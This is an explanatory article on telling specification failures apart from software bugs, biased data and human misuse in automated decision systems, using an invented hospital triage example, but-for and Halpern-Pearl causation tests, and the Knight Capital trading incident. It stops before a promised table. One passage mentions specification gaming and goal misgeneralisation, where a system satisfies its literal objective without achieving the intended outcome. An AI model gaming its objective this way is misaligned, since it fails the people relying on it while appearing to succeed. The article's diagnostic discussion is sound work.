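# Telling specification failures apart from software bugs, biased data and human misuse

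## What does it mean to blame the objective, the code, the data or the people?

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks, approves or refuses people, or recommends such a decision to someone else. Hospitals use these systems to allot care, employers to sort job applications, and governments to calculate benefits. When a system causes harm, its operator, a regulator or a court may carry out a post-mortem, an investigation that sets out what happened, why, and what should change. Most explanations of the harm fall into four categories: someone stated the objective wrongly, the code did not carry out the objective, the data did not represent the people affected, or the people who ran the system made bad choices with it.

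Failures caused by the objective, the code, the data or the people can look identical from outside. Suppose a hospital group runs a care programme for patients with several chronic illnesses, in which nurses telephone them every week and book their appointments. The programme has only five hundred places, so a computer program scores every patient and the clinics offer places to those with the highest scores first. After a year, an auditor finds that the clinics turned away forty seriously ill patients while admitting healthier people. This case is invented, but much the same puzzle arose with a real hospital algorithm.

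Several explanations fit the auditor's forty files. The managers may have wanted to find the sickest patients but ordered a program that ranks people by what they will cost next year. Very ill patients who seldom see a doctor cost little, so the program ranks them near the bottom, as specified. Or the managers may have rightly ordered a count of active illnesses, but the routine that imports records misreads one clinic's dates and discards its diagnoses. Or the code may be sound, but the program learned to predict illness from past records that came almost entirely from city hospitals, so it predicts poorly for rural patients. Or the scores may have been right, with the forty patients near the top of the list, but clinic staff passed over them because the group pays clinics per patient and these patients would have taken up the most nursing time.

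### Three levels of specification

These explanations are easier to tell apart with separate names for what people wanted, what they wrote down and what they got. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI laboratory DeepMind supplied such names in the first post on the company's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The **ideal specification** is what the people responsible for a system wanted it to do, including the limits they would have insisted on if asked. The **design specification** is the objective, rule, target or requirement they actually wrote down and built to. The **revealed behaviour** is what the system does in use.

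Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, illustrate the levels with a robot that should ideally move a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The designers have to express this goal mathematically, perhaps with a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or for putting the mug in the wrong place. That formula doesn't penalise breaking the mug, so a robot that delivers a cracked mug to the right place on time loses no points. Rudner and Toner describe the design specification as typically an imperfect proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as cost stands in for illness in the hospital.

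This can happen without a robot. In their other example, a company's leaders want employees to understand a topic and require everyone to attend a training session once a year, but the employees sit through the session and mostly ignore it. In *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Alexander (2018) made the same point about DeepMind's terms, writing that the discrepancy is not restricted to machine learning, or even to software.

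Each of two causes now has a place. A *specification failure* is harm that arises because the design specification departs from the ideal one. The system can carry out its design faithfully and still do the harm, as the cost-ranking program does. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour of this sort, which satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome; they compare it to a student who gets the right answers by copying someone else's homework. A *software bug* sits one level down, between design and behaviour. It is a fault in code, configuration or deployment that makes a system depart from its design specification, and the misread dates are a plain instance. (In systems that learn from examples this lower gap can open without any bug, since, as DeepMind (2022) reported, a system can come to pursue the wrong goal even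 after training with a correct specification.)

The same division appears in older work on computer reliability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that tried to settle the field's vocabulary, says a service can fail either because it does not comply with its functional specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The paper also separates a fault from the error it causes and from the failure that users see. In the hospital, the line of code that misreads dates is the fault, the wrongly low score in the computer's memory is the error, and the refusal is the failure. The fault can lie dormant for months, until a record arrives from the one clinic that writes its dates differently. The paper defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so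 identifying the fault requires someone's judgment.

Of the three levels, the ideal specification is the hardest to establish, because nobody wrote it down and it is not obvious whose wishes count. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, ask whether the target should be an individual, a group, a company, a country or all of humanity, and whether it should be that party's instructions, intentions, interests or values. The diagnosis can depend on this choice. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of recorded incidents, describes a program that Starbucks used to allocate shifts according to predicted store traffic. It prioritised cost savings for the company, and employees' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, with hours varying dramatically from week to week. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause hardship.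 Whether this was a specification failure then depends on whether the managers would have insisted on steadier hours if someone had asked them beforehand.

### Why data and people do not fit neatly

Data can cause either gap. The hospital program learned from city records. If its designers chose to sample city hospitals, that choice was part of the design, and the design departed from the managers' wish for a program that served all their patients. If the designers asked for records from every clinic and a failed transfer lost the rural ones, the system departed from its design and the cause is a bug. Sometimes there is no real plan. Kenton and colleagues point out that a designer who needs a very large amount of data may make do with an existing dataset, because collecting and auditing a new one would be expensive.

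Their own solution is to widen "specification" to include the training data and the training process as well as the stated goal, so that skewed data counts as misspecification. They even list bugs in a reward function (the formula that scores a learning system's actions) among the ways to misspecify a goal. This broad definition suits a catalogue of designers' mistakes. In a post-mortem, it would give the same name to at least two of the hospital's stories, the cost ranking and the city records, and possibly to the misread dates too, although each needs different work from different people. It is more practical to treat *unrepresentative data* as a separate cause, meaning training data in which some of the people or situations the system handles in use are missing or too rare.

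A dataset can also be wrong because of its labels, regardless of who is missing from it. Many models learn from examples paired with answers, and the answer a model learns to predict, called its *target variable* or label, is an objective stored in the data. Rudner and Toner discuss a résumé-rating tool that Amazon developed. It learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, and it gave lower ratings to résumés with female-coded language, such as the "women's" in "women's chess club captain". Many people would call this biased data, but Rudner and Toner call it misspecification. The designers wanted high ratings for strong candidates and built a tool that gave high ratings to candidates who resembled earlier hires. The distinction matters in practice because training on more résumés from the same hiring decisions would probably have produced the same problem.

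People are harder to place than data because they both develop systems and use them. Avižienis and colleagues put human developers in a system's development environment, and users and administrators in its use environment. They also count every modification during use as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development. An *operator* is a person or organisation that runs or supervises a finished system or acts on its outputs. If a hospital administrator rewrites the ranking rule to save money eighteen months after the system enters use, she is an operator doing a designer's work, and refusals caused by the new rule result from a changed objective as much as from her conduct.

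*Misuse* is narrower than operator error. It means using a system for a purpose, or in a way, that the user knew or should have known to be wrong. There may be no gap between design and behaviour, since human misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*). Similarly, Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent.

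Kenton and colleagues distinguish malicious use from accidental misuse, in which a user misunderstands the system's outputs. A nurse who reads a high score as a sign of good health because nobody explained the scale has made a mistake that a better manual might have prevented. Other operators understand the output but feel unable to act against it. Hoffmann's example is NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of opioid misuse and overdose. Its vendor stresses that the score should only inform decisions, but many American states require doctors by law to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs. In some states, the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences rely heavily on the scores, and patients with a legitimate need struggle to get their medicine. It would be strange to call those doctors misusers, but their decisions are still part of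 the explanation.

### Verification and validation

Engineers already had a check for each of the two gaps. *Verification* checks whether the builders met the written specification, and *validation* checks whether they specified the right thing. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 wording: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

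According to *Product Validation*, in NASA's engineering handbook, verification provides objective evidence that a product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation compares the product with what customers and users expect of it in its intended setting. Under *Product Verification*, engineers, technicians or similar staff run verification tests in a controlled environment, where failures are easier to analyse. Validation tests take place under realistic conditions and measure how well the product suits typical users.

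For the hospital, verification would mean feeding in made-up patients and checking their scores against the requirement. That would expose the misread dates if the test included patients from the clinic with the unusual format. The cost-ranking program would pass this check. Validation would mean giving the ranked list to doctors who know the patients and asking whether the people at the top are the ones who need the nurses. That could reveal the wrong objective and quite possibly the shortage of rural data. It might also reveal staff passing people over, if the real clinics allotted places during the trial.

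When a system passes verification but fails validation, the specification is therefore often at fault, so NASA urges projects to work out early how people will use the product and to keep talking to them. But the handbook also lists other reasons for a failed validation, including untrained operators, procedures that staff did not follow, and verification that was inadequate the first time. A failed validation narrows the possible causes, but investigators still have to work out which ones apply.

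Both checks also apply to requirements, before there is any product to test. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) verify a set of requirements by asking whether it is correct and complete, and validate it by asking whether it properly represents the customer's need. The requirement "Rank patients by next year's expected cost" is clear and easy to test, but talking to a ward nurse might have shown that it was the wrong requirement.

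### The repair each cause calls for

| Cause | Where the trouble lies | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated objective | Between the ideal and the design specification | Restate the objective, then rebuild or retrain the system to match |
| Software bug | Between the design specification and the revealed behaviour | Fix the code, configuration or deployment, and test it |
| Unrepresentative data | In either gap, depending on what the designers asked for and what they received | Collect data on the missing people or situations, then retrain |
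| Operators' choices | In how people run the system or act on its outputs | Change training, authority or incentives |

Fixing one cause of a failure may do nothing about another. Suppose the hospital's program ranks patients by predicted cost, and investigators blame the data. The supplier adds thousands of rural records and retrains the program, which now predicts cost more accurately for everybody but still puts ill people whose care costs little at the bottom. If investigators blame the staff instead, and the hospital trains them to follow the scores, the staff will refuse the same patients more consistently. Hoffmann concludes from real incidents that performance standards and testing can reduce technical failures but will not fix the limits of human oversight.

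The repairs also differ in size, which gives an organisation under pressure a reason to hope that the fault is a bug. A bug may need only one changed line, although NASA warns that a correction can break something that used to work and recommends rerunning the old acceptance tests afterwards (regression testing). Restating an objective can force a redesign and new negotiations with the people who ordered the system, and NASA acknowledges that some projects are cancelled at that point.

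A broad label is not enough to determine which repair to make. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to "AI failures", a category that covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Her examples include an algorithm that set the hours of home care for disabled people in Arkansas. It cut many recipients' hours drastically although their needs had not changed. Scrutiny in court revealed that it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of the programme's beneficiaries. The label "AI failure" is accurate whether programmers miscoded sound rules or faithfully coded rules that dealt badly with those conditions. The programmers should correct the code in the first case, and officials should rewrite the rules in the second.

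An incident can also have more than one cause, as Hoffmann found in her sample. The hospital could easily have both a program that ranks by cost and clinics that avoid demanding patients. If the supplier corrects only the ranking, the clinics will still pass over some of the forty, and if the managers correct only the payments, many of those patients will never get near the top of the list. For each factor, an investigator has to ask whether the harm would still have happened if that factor had been right and everything else had stayed the same. This is called the but-for test.

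## How can an investigation test which cause was at work?

The but-for test used in post-mortems comes from the courts, which use it to decide whether a defendant's conduct caused an injury. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, sets it out for negligence cases in four steps. The court identifies the injury, then the conduct that may have been negligent. Next, it imagines the same events with that conduct corrected just enough to make it non-negligent, "changing nothing else". Finally, it asks whether the claimant would probably not have been injured.

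The correction goes only as far as necessary, so a court compares a speeding driver with the same driver at a safe speed, not with one who never drove. Robertson also describes a man who hurts himself by using a product dangerously and sues because it carried no warning. He will probably lose if he admits that he would not have read one. By the same reasoning, a hospital can't blame a supplier for leaving a caution out of a manual that nobody at the hospital would have opened.

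For an automated decision system, the test runs roughly as follows.

1. Describe the harm as a set of particular decisions, such as the refusal of forty named patients, rather than as "bias" or "a malfunction".
2. Establish the ideal specification from evidence that predates the harm.
3. For each suspected factor, write down what it was and what it would have been if correct.
4. Correct one factor in a copy of the system, leave the others as they were, and run the copy on the same cases. Where a rerun is impossible, estimate what would have happened.
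5. See whether the harm has gone, put the factor back as it was, and try the next one.

The evidence for the ideal specification has to date from before anyone knew of the harm, because people's accounts of what they wanted change after a scandal. Managers have a reason to say that they always meant to put the sickest patients first, and the supplier has a reason to say that the managers asked for cost savings. Earlier documents, such as a board paper, an invitation to tender or the success criteria for a pilot, are harder to reinterpret. If the board paper gave the aim as reaching "the patients in greatest medical need", ranking by cost departed from it. If the stated aim was to cut next year's spending, the program did what the managers wanted, and the fault was in that aim.

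The investigator also checks each factor against its own standard of correctness: the objective against the ideal specification, the code against the design specification, the training data against the people the system serves, and the staff's conduct against the instructions and authority they had.

How certain the answer is depends on whether a rerun is possible. A scoring program will give the same scores for the same stored records, so rerunning it settles what it would have done. Engineers can sometimes replay an AI agent's logged run in much the same way. Nobody can rerun a clinic's staff, so an investigator has to estimate what would have happened, perhaps from similar clinics that followed the list. Courts face the same uncertainty, and Robertson explains that a claimant normally has to show only that the conduct was more likely than not a cause, which judges often describe as a likelihood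 above fifty percent.

When investigators change one part of a system to test whether it caused a failure, they hold the other parts fixed but let their outputs change. Research on image-captioning software shows how this works in practice. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses a system that produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it. The object-detection component had detected a blender with low confidence, and the sentence-writing component had then produced an implausible sentence, so either could be to blame.

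*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) proposes a way to test a system made of several components without first repairing them. People simulate the repair of one component, for instance by deleting the clumsy sentences that the language component wrote. The remaining components then run on the corrected material, and other people rate the system's output before and after. To simulate several repairs, investigators make them in the order the components run, so that each later component receives what the repaired earlier ones would have sent it.

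### An invented programme with 200 places

Suppose a care programme has 200 places and 400 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. In each group, 100 people are severely ill, with a true score of 10, and 100 are moderately ill, with a true score of 7. A board paper from the year before confirms that the managers wanted to admit the sickest patients, so the places should go to the 200 who are severely ill. But something multiplies group B's scores by 0.6.

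| Patients | Number | True score | Score on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, severely ill | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Group A, moderately ill | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| Group B, severely ill | 100 | 10 | 6 |
| Group B, moderately ill | 100 | 7 | 4.2 |

All 200 places go to group A, and no severely ill patient from group B gets in. This example is invented and much simpler than any real case, so the reader can change one factor at a time and follow the arithmetic.

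One possible cause is the target variable. The program accurately predicts the cost of care, but care for a group B patient costs 60% as much as care for an equally ill group A patient, perhaps because group B patients live further from a hospital and go less often.

A bug could produce the same list. Suppose the program scores illness as the managers asked, and each clinic sends its scores to a central computer. Group B's clinics once used a longer scale, so the computer multiplied their scores by 0.6 to convert them to the common scale. Those clinics now use the common scale themselves, but nobody removed the conversion.

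Or the target and the code may be right while the training data contained almost nobody from group B. The program learned what severe illness looks like in group A, misses the signs in group B, and underestimates that group's scores by 40%. (A real model's errors would vary from patient to patient.)

Finally, the scores may be right, with all 200 severely ill patients at 10, but the clinic staff may pass over everyone from group B and continue down the list to group A's moderately ill patients. An auditor could not distinguish this from the other versions by looking only at admissions, but could by checking the scores too, because the refused patients' files would show 10 instead of 6. The cost target, the faulty conversion and the thin data all leave the same 6 in the file, so the auditor needs the test to separate them.

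The next table gives the number of severely ill group B patients who get in when each cause meets each repair.

| Cause at work | Predict illness, not cost | Remove the conversion | Retrain with enough group B records | Make staff follow the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost as the target | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty conversion | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B missing from training data | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
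| Staff pass over group B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Most of the zeros occur because the repair had nothing to correct. Making staff follow the list changes nothing if they already follow it. Retraining a cost model on more group B records only makes its cost predictions more accurate, so the figure for the severely ill stays at 6.

An investigator doesn't know at first which row describes the case, so she tries the repairs on a copy and sees which of them gets the 100 patients admitted. In real records the scores would be scattered, and a repair might get only 60 of them admitted. The factor it corrects was then a but-for cause of those 60 refusals, and she still has to explain the other 40.

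### When two faults are each enough

Now suppose that the program predicts cost and the central computer also applies the faulty conversion. Each multiplies group B's scores by 0.6, so the scores of the severely ill fall to 10 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6. The investigator corrects the target, and their scores rise to 6, still below the 7 of group A's moderately ill, so nobody from group B gets in. She then restores the cost target and removes the conversion, and the result is the same. If she stops there, she will report that neither factor caused the refusals. If she corrects both at once, the scores return to 10 and all 100 patients get in.

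An outcome is *overdetermined* when it has two or more causes, each sufficient on its own. This can mislead post-mortems because organisations often test repairs one at a time. The engineer who removes the conversion sees no change in admissions and concludes that the conversion was harmless. The team responsible for the target runs its own trial and concludes the same about the target.

A court made this mistake in *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, a 1928 Alabama case that Robertson describes. A company rented out a car with no working brakes, and the driver hit someone without ever pressing the brake pedal. Neither working brakes nor pressing the pedal would have prevented the accident on its own. The injured person sued only the rental company, and the court found the company not liable, on reasoning that would have cleared the driver too. The legal scholar William Prosser thought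 the result badly wrong and proposed holding each party liable for destroying the victim's claim against the other. Investigators conducting a post-mortem can avoid the mistake more simply, by trying the corrections in combination.

Two faults overdetermine a harm only if each is large enough to cause it alone. Severely ill people in Group B get in whenever their score stays above 7, so a fault can keep them out by itself only if it multiplies their scores by less than 0.7. The next table varies the two multipliers.

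| Cost target multiplies by | Conversion multiplies by | Score as run | Score with only the target corrected | Score with only the conversion removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 6 | 6 |

If both faults have multipliers of 0.8, correcting either one would get the 100 patients admitted, so both are but-for causes. If the multipliers are 0.6 and 0.9, only the cost target is a but-for cause. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the US Supreme Court described the but-for test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". It added that events often have several but-for causes, as when two cars crash because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn.

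An example in Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, has the same structure. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it took 80, only the company that dumped 100 is. If it took 50, neither is. Halpern adds that in the 80-kilogram case, the smaller polluter would typically still be considered a contributing cause in law.

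In a post-mortem, a *contributing cause* is a factor that made the harm more likely or worse but wasn't enough to produce it alone. The mild conversion fault, which multiplies by 0.9, fits that description. It didn't change this year's refusals, but it made refusal more likely by lowering scores. If group B's care had cost 75% as much as group A's, group B's severely ill would have scored 7.5 and got in without the fault, but scored 6.75 and stayed out with it.

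One fault can also hide another. Suppose the central computer wrongly multiplies group B's scores by 1.5. With the cost target, the scores come to 10 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 9, and the severely ill get in. An engineer who removes this bug will lower the scores to 6 and shut out all 100. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* notes that the same can happen in captioning systems, where quality can drop after someone fixes a component. The drop is a useful sign that another part had been relying on the error.

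The safest procedure is to run every combination of corrected and uncorrected factors. Four factors give 16 combinations, which a computer can run quickly. Twenty give more than a million, so investigators have to choose which to try.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause

The but-for test follows David Hume's 1748 definition of a cause as something without which its effect would never have come about. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when a second cause would have produced the effect anyway. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl offer a definition that keeps Hume's idea but applies it more flexibly. They call a particular event that brought about a particular outcome its *actual cause*, as opposed to the general kind of cause in "smoking causes cancer".

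They begin with a model, which is a list of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and the investigator can override any equation to work out what would have happened. The programme with two faults of 0.6 needs only three variables. T is 1 if the program predicts cost and 0 if it predicts illness. C is 1 if the faulty conversion is in place and 0 if not. H is 1 if group B's severely ill stay out and 0 if they get in. The equation for H sets it to 1 whenever T or C is 1. In the actual case, all three are 1.

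In the actual case, the refusals (H) did not depend on the target (T), because the conversion (C) would have kept H at 1 anyway. Halpern and Pearl observe that an effect may still depend on its cause under some contingency, meaning some change to the other variables. Here, the refusals would have depended entirely on the target if someone had removed the conversion. The investigator may therefore set C to 0, contrary to fact, and apply the but-for test to that case.

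A test that lets the investigator imagine any contingency would find too many causes. Halpern and Pearl give the example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives, and most people would call fire A the actual cause. But if the investigator may imagine that fire A never started, the loss of the house depends on fire B, so fire B would also count as a cause even though it never reached the house. The definition therefore has to exclude contingencies that interfere with the process that did the damage.

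In its formal version, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: The investigator can divide the model's variables into a set Z, which contains X, and a set W, and can find an alternative value x′ for X and values w′ for W such that (a) setting X to x′ and W to w′ makes φ false, and (b) with X kept at x, φ stays true when she sets any part of W to its values in w′, even if she also returns any part of Z to its actual values.
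- AC3: X is minimal, so that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

Part (a) applies the but-for test under a contingency. Part (b) restricts this test by requiring that X can sustain the outcome when the contingency holds. AC3 removes irrelevant details. Without it, the combination of dropping a lit match and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire.

To test the cost target (T), the investigator puts the faulty conversion (C) in W and sets it to 0. With T also at 0, the severely ill score 10 and get in, which satisfies part (a). With T back at 1 and C still at 0, they score 6 and stay out, which satisfies part (b), so the cost target is an actual cause. The same steps with T and C exchanged show that the faulty conversion is one too. Both therefore count as causes under this definition, though neither did under the simple test.

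The mild conversion fault of 0.9 fails part (b), because once the investigator corrects the target, the fault leaves the severely ill at 9 and they still get in. But this result depends on which costs the model allows. If group B's care can cost 75% as much as group A's, she can use that as the contingency. The mild fault then lowers the severely ill from 7.5 to 6.75, which keeps them out, so it becomes an actual cause. Halpern finds the same oddity in the river example, where whether the smaller polluter counts as a cause can depend on whether the larger one could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. He admits that the right answer isn't clear.

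Halpern's own revision removes the freedom to imagine other values. His version of AC2 lets the investigator hold other variables at the values they actually had, and nothing else:

- Modified AC2: There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that setting X to x′ while holding W at w makes φ false.

Under this version, neither fault of 0.6 is a cause alone, because the other fault is actually present and the investigator may no longer suppose it absent. The two together are the cause, since changing both T and C changes H but changing only one does not. Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". If the two faults are 0.8 instead, each is a cause on its own.

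The revised definition seems more useful for a post-mortem because it separates two cases that the earlier one treats alike. Under the earlier definition, the conversion is a cause whether both multipliers are 0.8 or both are 0.6, even though removing it would have helped the patients in only one of those cases. When two faults form a single cause under the revised definition, the people responsible know that fixing only one will not be enough.

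Holding facts at their actual values also helps when one cause acts before another can. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks men's credit but rejects every woman without checking hers. The bank refuses Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused her. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have refused her because she is a woman. The but-for test therefore identifies neither her gender nor her credit as a cause. But the bank never ran a credit check, so Alice never failed one. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and changes only her gender, Alice gets the loan, so her gender was the actual cause of the refusal and her credit was not.

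The care programme could have the same structure. Suppose that clinic staff throw out group B's referrals before the program scores them, and that the program would have ranked those patients by cost. By Alice's reasoning, the staff caused the refusals and the cost target did not, because the program never ranked these patients. That is correct, but if the hospital corrects only the staff's conduct, the cost target will keep group B out next year. A post-mortem has to explain what happened and recommend what should change, so it needs to report both the actual cause and the fault that would have kept these patients out anyway.

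Some investigators will want to express shared causes as a number. Urbaniak and colleagues cite a measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern, the degree of responsibility, which equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor. A fault that passes the simple but-for test has k = 0 and a degree of 1. In the programme with two faults that each multiplied the scores by 0.6, k is 1 for each fault, so each has a degree of 1/2. If group B's absence from the training data also multiplied the scores by 0.6, correcting any two faults would still leave the severely ill at 6, and each of the three would have a degree of 1/3. The degree depends on the number of other faults that would have to be corrected, not on how careless anybody was, so it would be a mistake to use it to divide compensation.

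The main practical obstacle is the number of combinations of factors to search. Urbaniak and colleagues say exact methods are infeasible for anything larger than small models, and propose sampling combinations at random and averaging the results. Their method needs a trained model of how the factors influence each other, which few organisations will have, and a limited sample can miss a rare combination that matters.

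### What "correct" means

Every version of the test depends on what the investigator chooses to correct and what they correct it to. Suppose the investigator leaves all the faults in place but gives the programme 300 places instead of 200. The first 200 go to group A, and the next 100 go to the severely ill people in group B. The harm disappears, so the limit of 200 places was a but-for cause. But the limit probably shouldn't count as a fault. If the managers had money for only 200 places and everyone accepted that, it was a background condition.

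Halpern and Pearl discuss the same choice using oxygen and fire. A fire needs oxygen, but a model of a forest fire usually takes oxygen for granted, and whatever a model leaves out cannot be a cause in it. An investigator of fires on Mount Everest, where the air is thin, might include it. Two reasonable models of the same events can therefore give different causes. Halpern and Pearl regard this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model represents the events better, and people already argue about that in court. In a post-mortem, someone therefore has to write the model down and defend it. A hospital board that commissions the inquiry might prefer a model that leaves out the budget, which would rule out the budget as a cause.

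The choice of standard also affects the answer within a single factor. In the version where group B is nearly absent from the training data, "correct" data could mean data in which group B's share matches its share of the patients, or data that make the program equally accurate for both groups. If group B's medical histories are short and uninformative, matching its share might raise the multiplier only from 0.6 to 0.65, so its severely ill patients would score 6.5 and still be left out. The data would then be a but-for cause under the equal-accuracy standard but not under the matching-share standard, and a rerun can't show which standard is right.

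Investigators have to establish the ideal specification before they rerun the program. A rerun can show that the program would have admitted the 100 patients if it had predicted illness, but not that it should have predicted illness. If the old documents don't show what it should have predicted, investigators can conclude only that the choice of target caused the refusals. Whether that choice was a mistake depends on a purpose that nobody recorded. Even after the test, people can still propose another requirement that would have prevented the harm, and engineers dispute whether every failure results from a missing requirement.

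### Factors that cannot change alone

The test also assumes that the investigator can change one factor without disturbing the rest. This is easy in the invented programme, but changing the target in a real one means finding another quantity to predict, which has its own faults. The managers might replace cost with the number of illnesses in a patient's record. If group B's patients seldom see a doctor, their records may contain only two thirds of their illnesses, so the severely ill among them would score about 6.7 and still be left out of the programme. An investigator could easily conclude that the cost target was harmless, when in fact both targets were bad proxies.

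Staff respond to scores, so the repair may change their behaviour. While group B's severely ill patients scored 6, below everyone who got a place, the clinics never had to decide whether to accept them. Once the program scores them at 10, some clinics may pass them over. The rerun shows who would have been at the top of the list, but whether those patients would have got in is a separate, less certain estimate. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, point out that people also use information that a model doesn't have, such as a test result that has just arrived, so a departure from the list is not necessarily a fault.

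Decisions also affect the records. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the cost of care and improve the patient's health. A year later, group A's patients will have cost more than they otherwise would have, partly because nurses telephoned them every week and booked their appointments. If the investigator reruns the program on that year's records, the cost ranking may look more accurate than it was, so she should use the records as they stood on the day of the decision.

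Sometimes an investigator can't test the parts of a system separately. The procedure in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* works only if each component has clearly defined inputs and outputs that a person can understand. Even then, when two consecutive components are entangled, repairing just one may not improve the final output. A supplier may also deliver the target, the training data and the code as one finished product and keep no copies of the parts. The investigator can then replace the whole product and see whether the patients get in. If they do, she has shown that the product caused the refusals, but she can't tell the supplier what to repair.

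## What does a pure software failure look like, and was Knight Capital one?

A pure software failure is caused by software bugs alone, with nothing wrong in the objective, the data or the operators' choices. It is easiest to diagnose when a correct copy of the system runs beside the faulty one. This happened by accident on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm that ran its order-routing software on eight servers. When the market opened, seven servers handled customers' orders as the firm intended, while the eighth began trading shares that nobody had asked for. In about 45 minutes, Knight built up unwanted positions that cost it more than $460 million.

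The main source for these events is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets, settled its case against the firm. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The document describes the firm's procedures more fully than its engineers' reasoning, perhaps because the SEC was investigating a breach of a rule on risk controls. Its chronology is still detailed enough for the but-for test.

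### The router and its unused code

Knight handled roughly 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Customers' orders passed through several of its systems before they reached SMARS, the router that sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. The SEC calls an order that arrived at SMARS a "parent" order, and the orders SMARS sent out to fill it "child" orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send out ten child orders for 100 shares each. Something then had to count the shares bought and stop the router when the total reached 1,000.

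Knight had once used a feature called Power Peg in this part of the router, and it relied on such a counter. The firm stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence to use it in another application. Nobody retested Power Peg after the move or discovered that it would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was full. For seven years, this was what Avižienis and colleagues would call a dormant fault.

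In July 2012, Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a pilot scheme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC had approved the scheme on 3 July, and trading was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for SMARS that was meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no setting that travelled with an order. A flag set to "yes" would put the order through the new scheme on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

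Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and the firm had no written procedure that required a review.

### The morning of 1 August

The earliest warning came at about 8:01 a.m. As SMARS processed some customers' orders for pre-market trading, another Knight system began sending automatic e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC considers them a missed opportunity to find the fault before the market opened.

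After the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. In the example of the 1,000-share order, the server would have sent its ten child orders and then kept sending more. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were full, but SMARS did not receive this information.

Power Peg processed 212 parent orders that morning. From these, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 19,000 trades per order, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

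The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Many accounts give Knight's loss as $440 million, the firm's own estimate, announced the day after the event. The SEC's higher figure dates from October 2013, after its investigation.

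### What the but-for test rules out

Knight's aim was to fill its customers' orders through the new programme and then stop. Knight showed this before the harm occurred, because it had written the new code for that purpose and meant to delete Power Peg. The seven servers with the new code carried out the aim correctly. However carefully Knight had stated that aim, the eighth server would have behaved in the same way, because it never received the new code.

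The other explanations for the unwanted trades are also easy to rule out. SMARS did not learn from examples, so it had no training data that could have been biased. The 212 orders were genuine, and nobody used the router for an improper purpose. The eighth server differed from the others in the code on it, which makes the comparison about as close to a controlled experiment as a real incident allows.

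The test is less helpful for choosing among the software faults. The table below shows the probable result of correcting each factor on its own. Some of these results are the SEC's conclusions, and the others follow from how the code worked.

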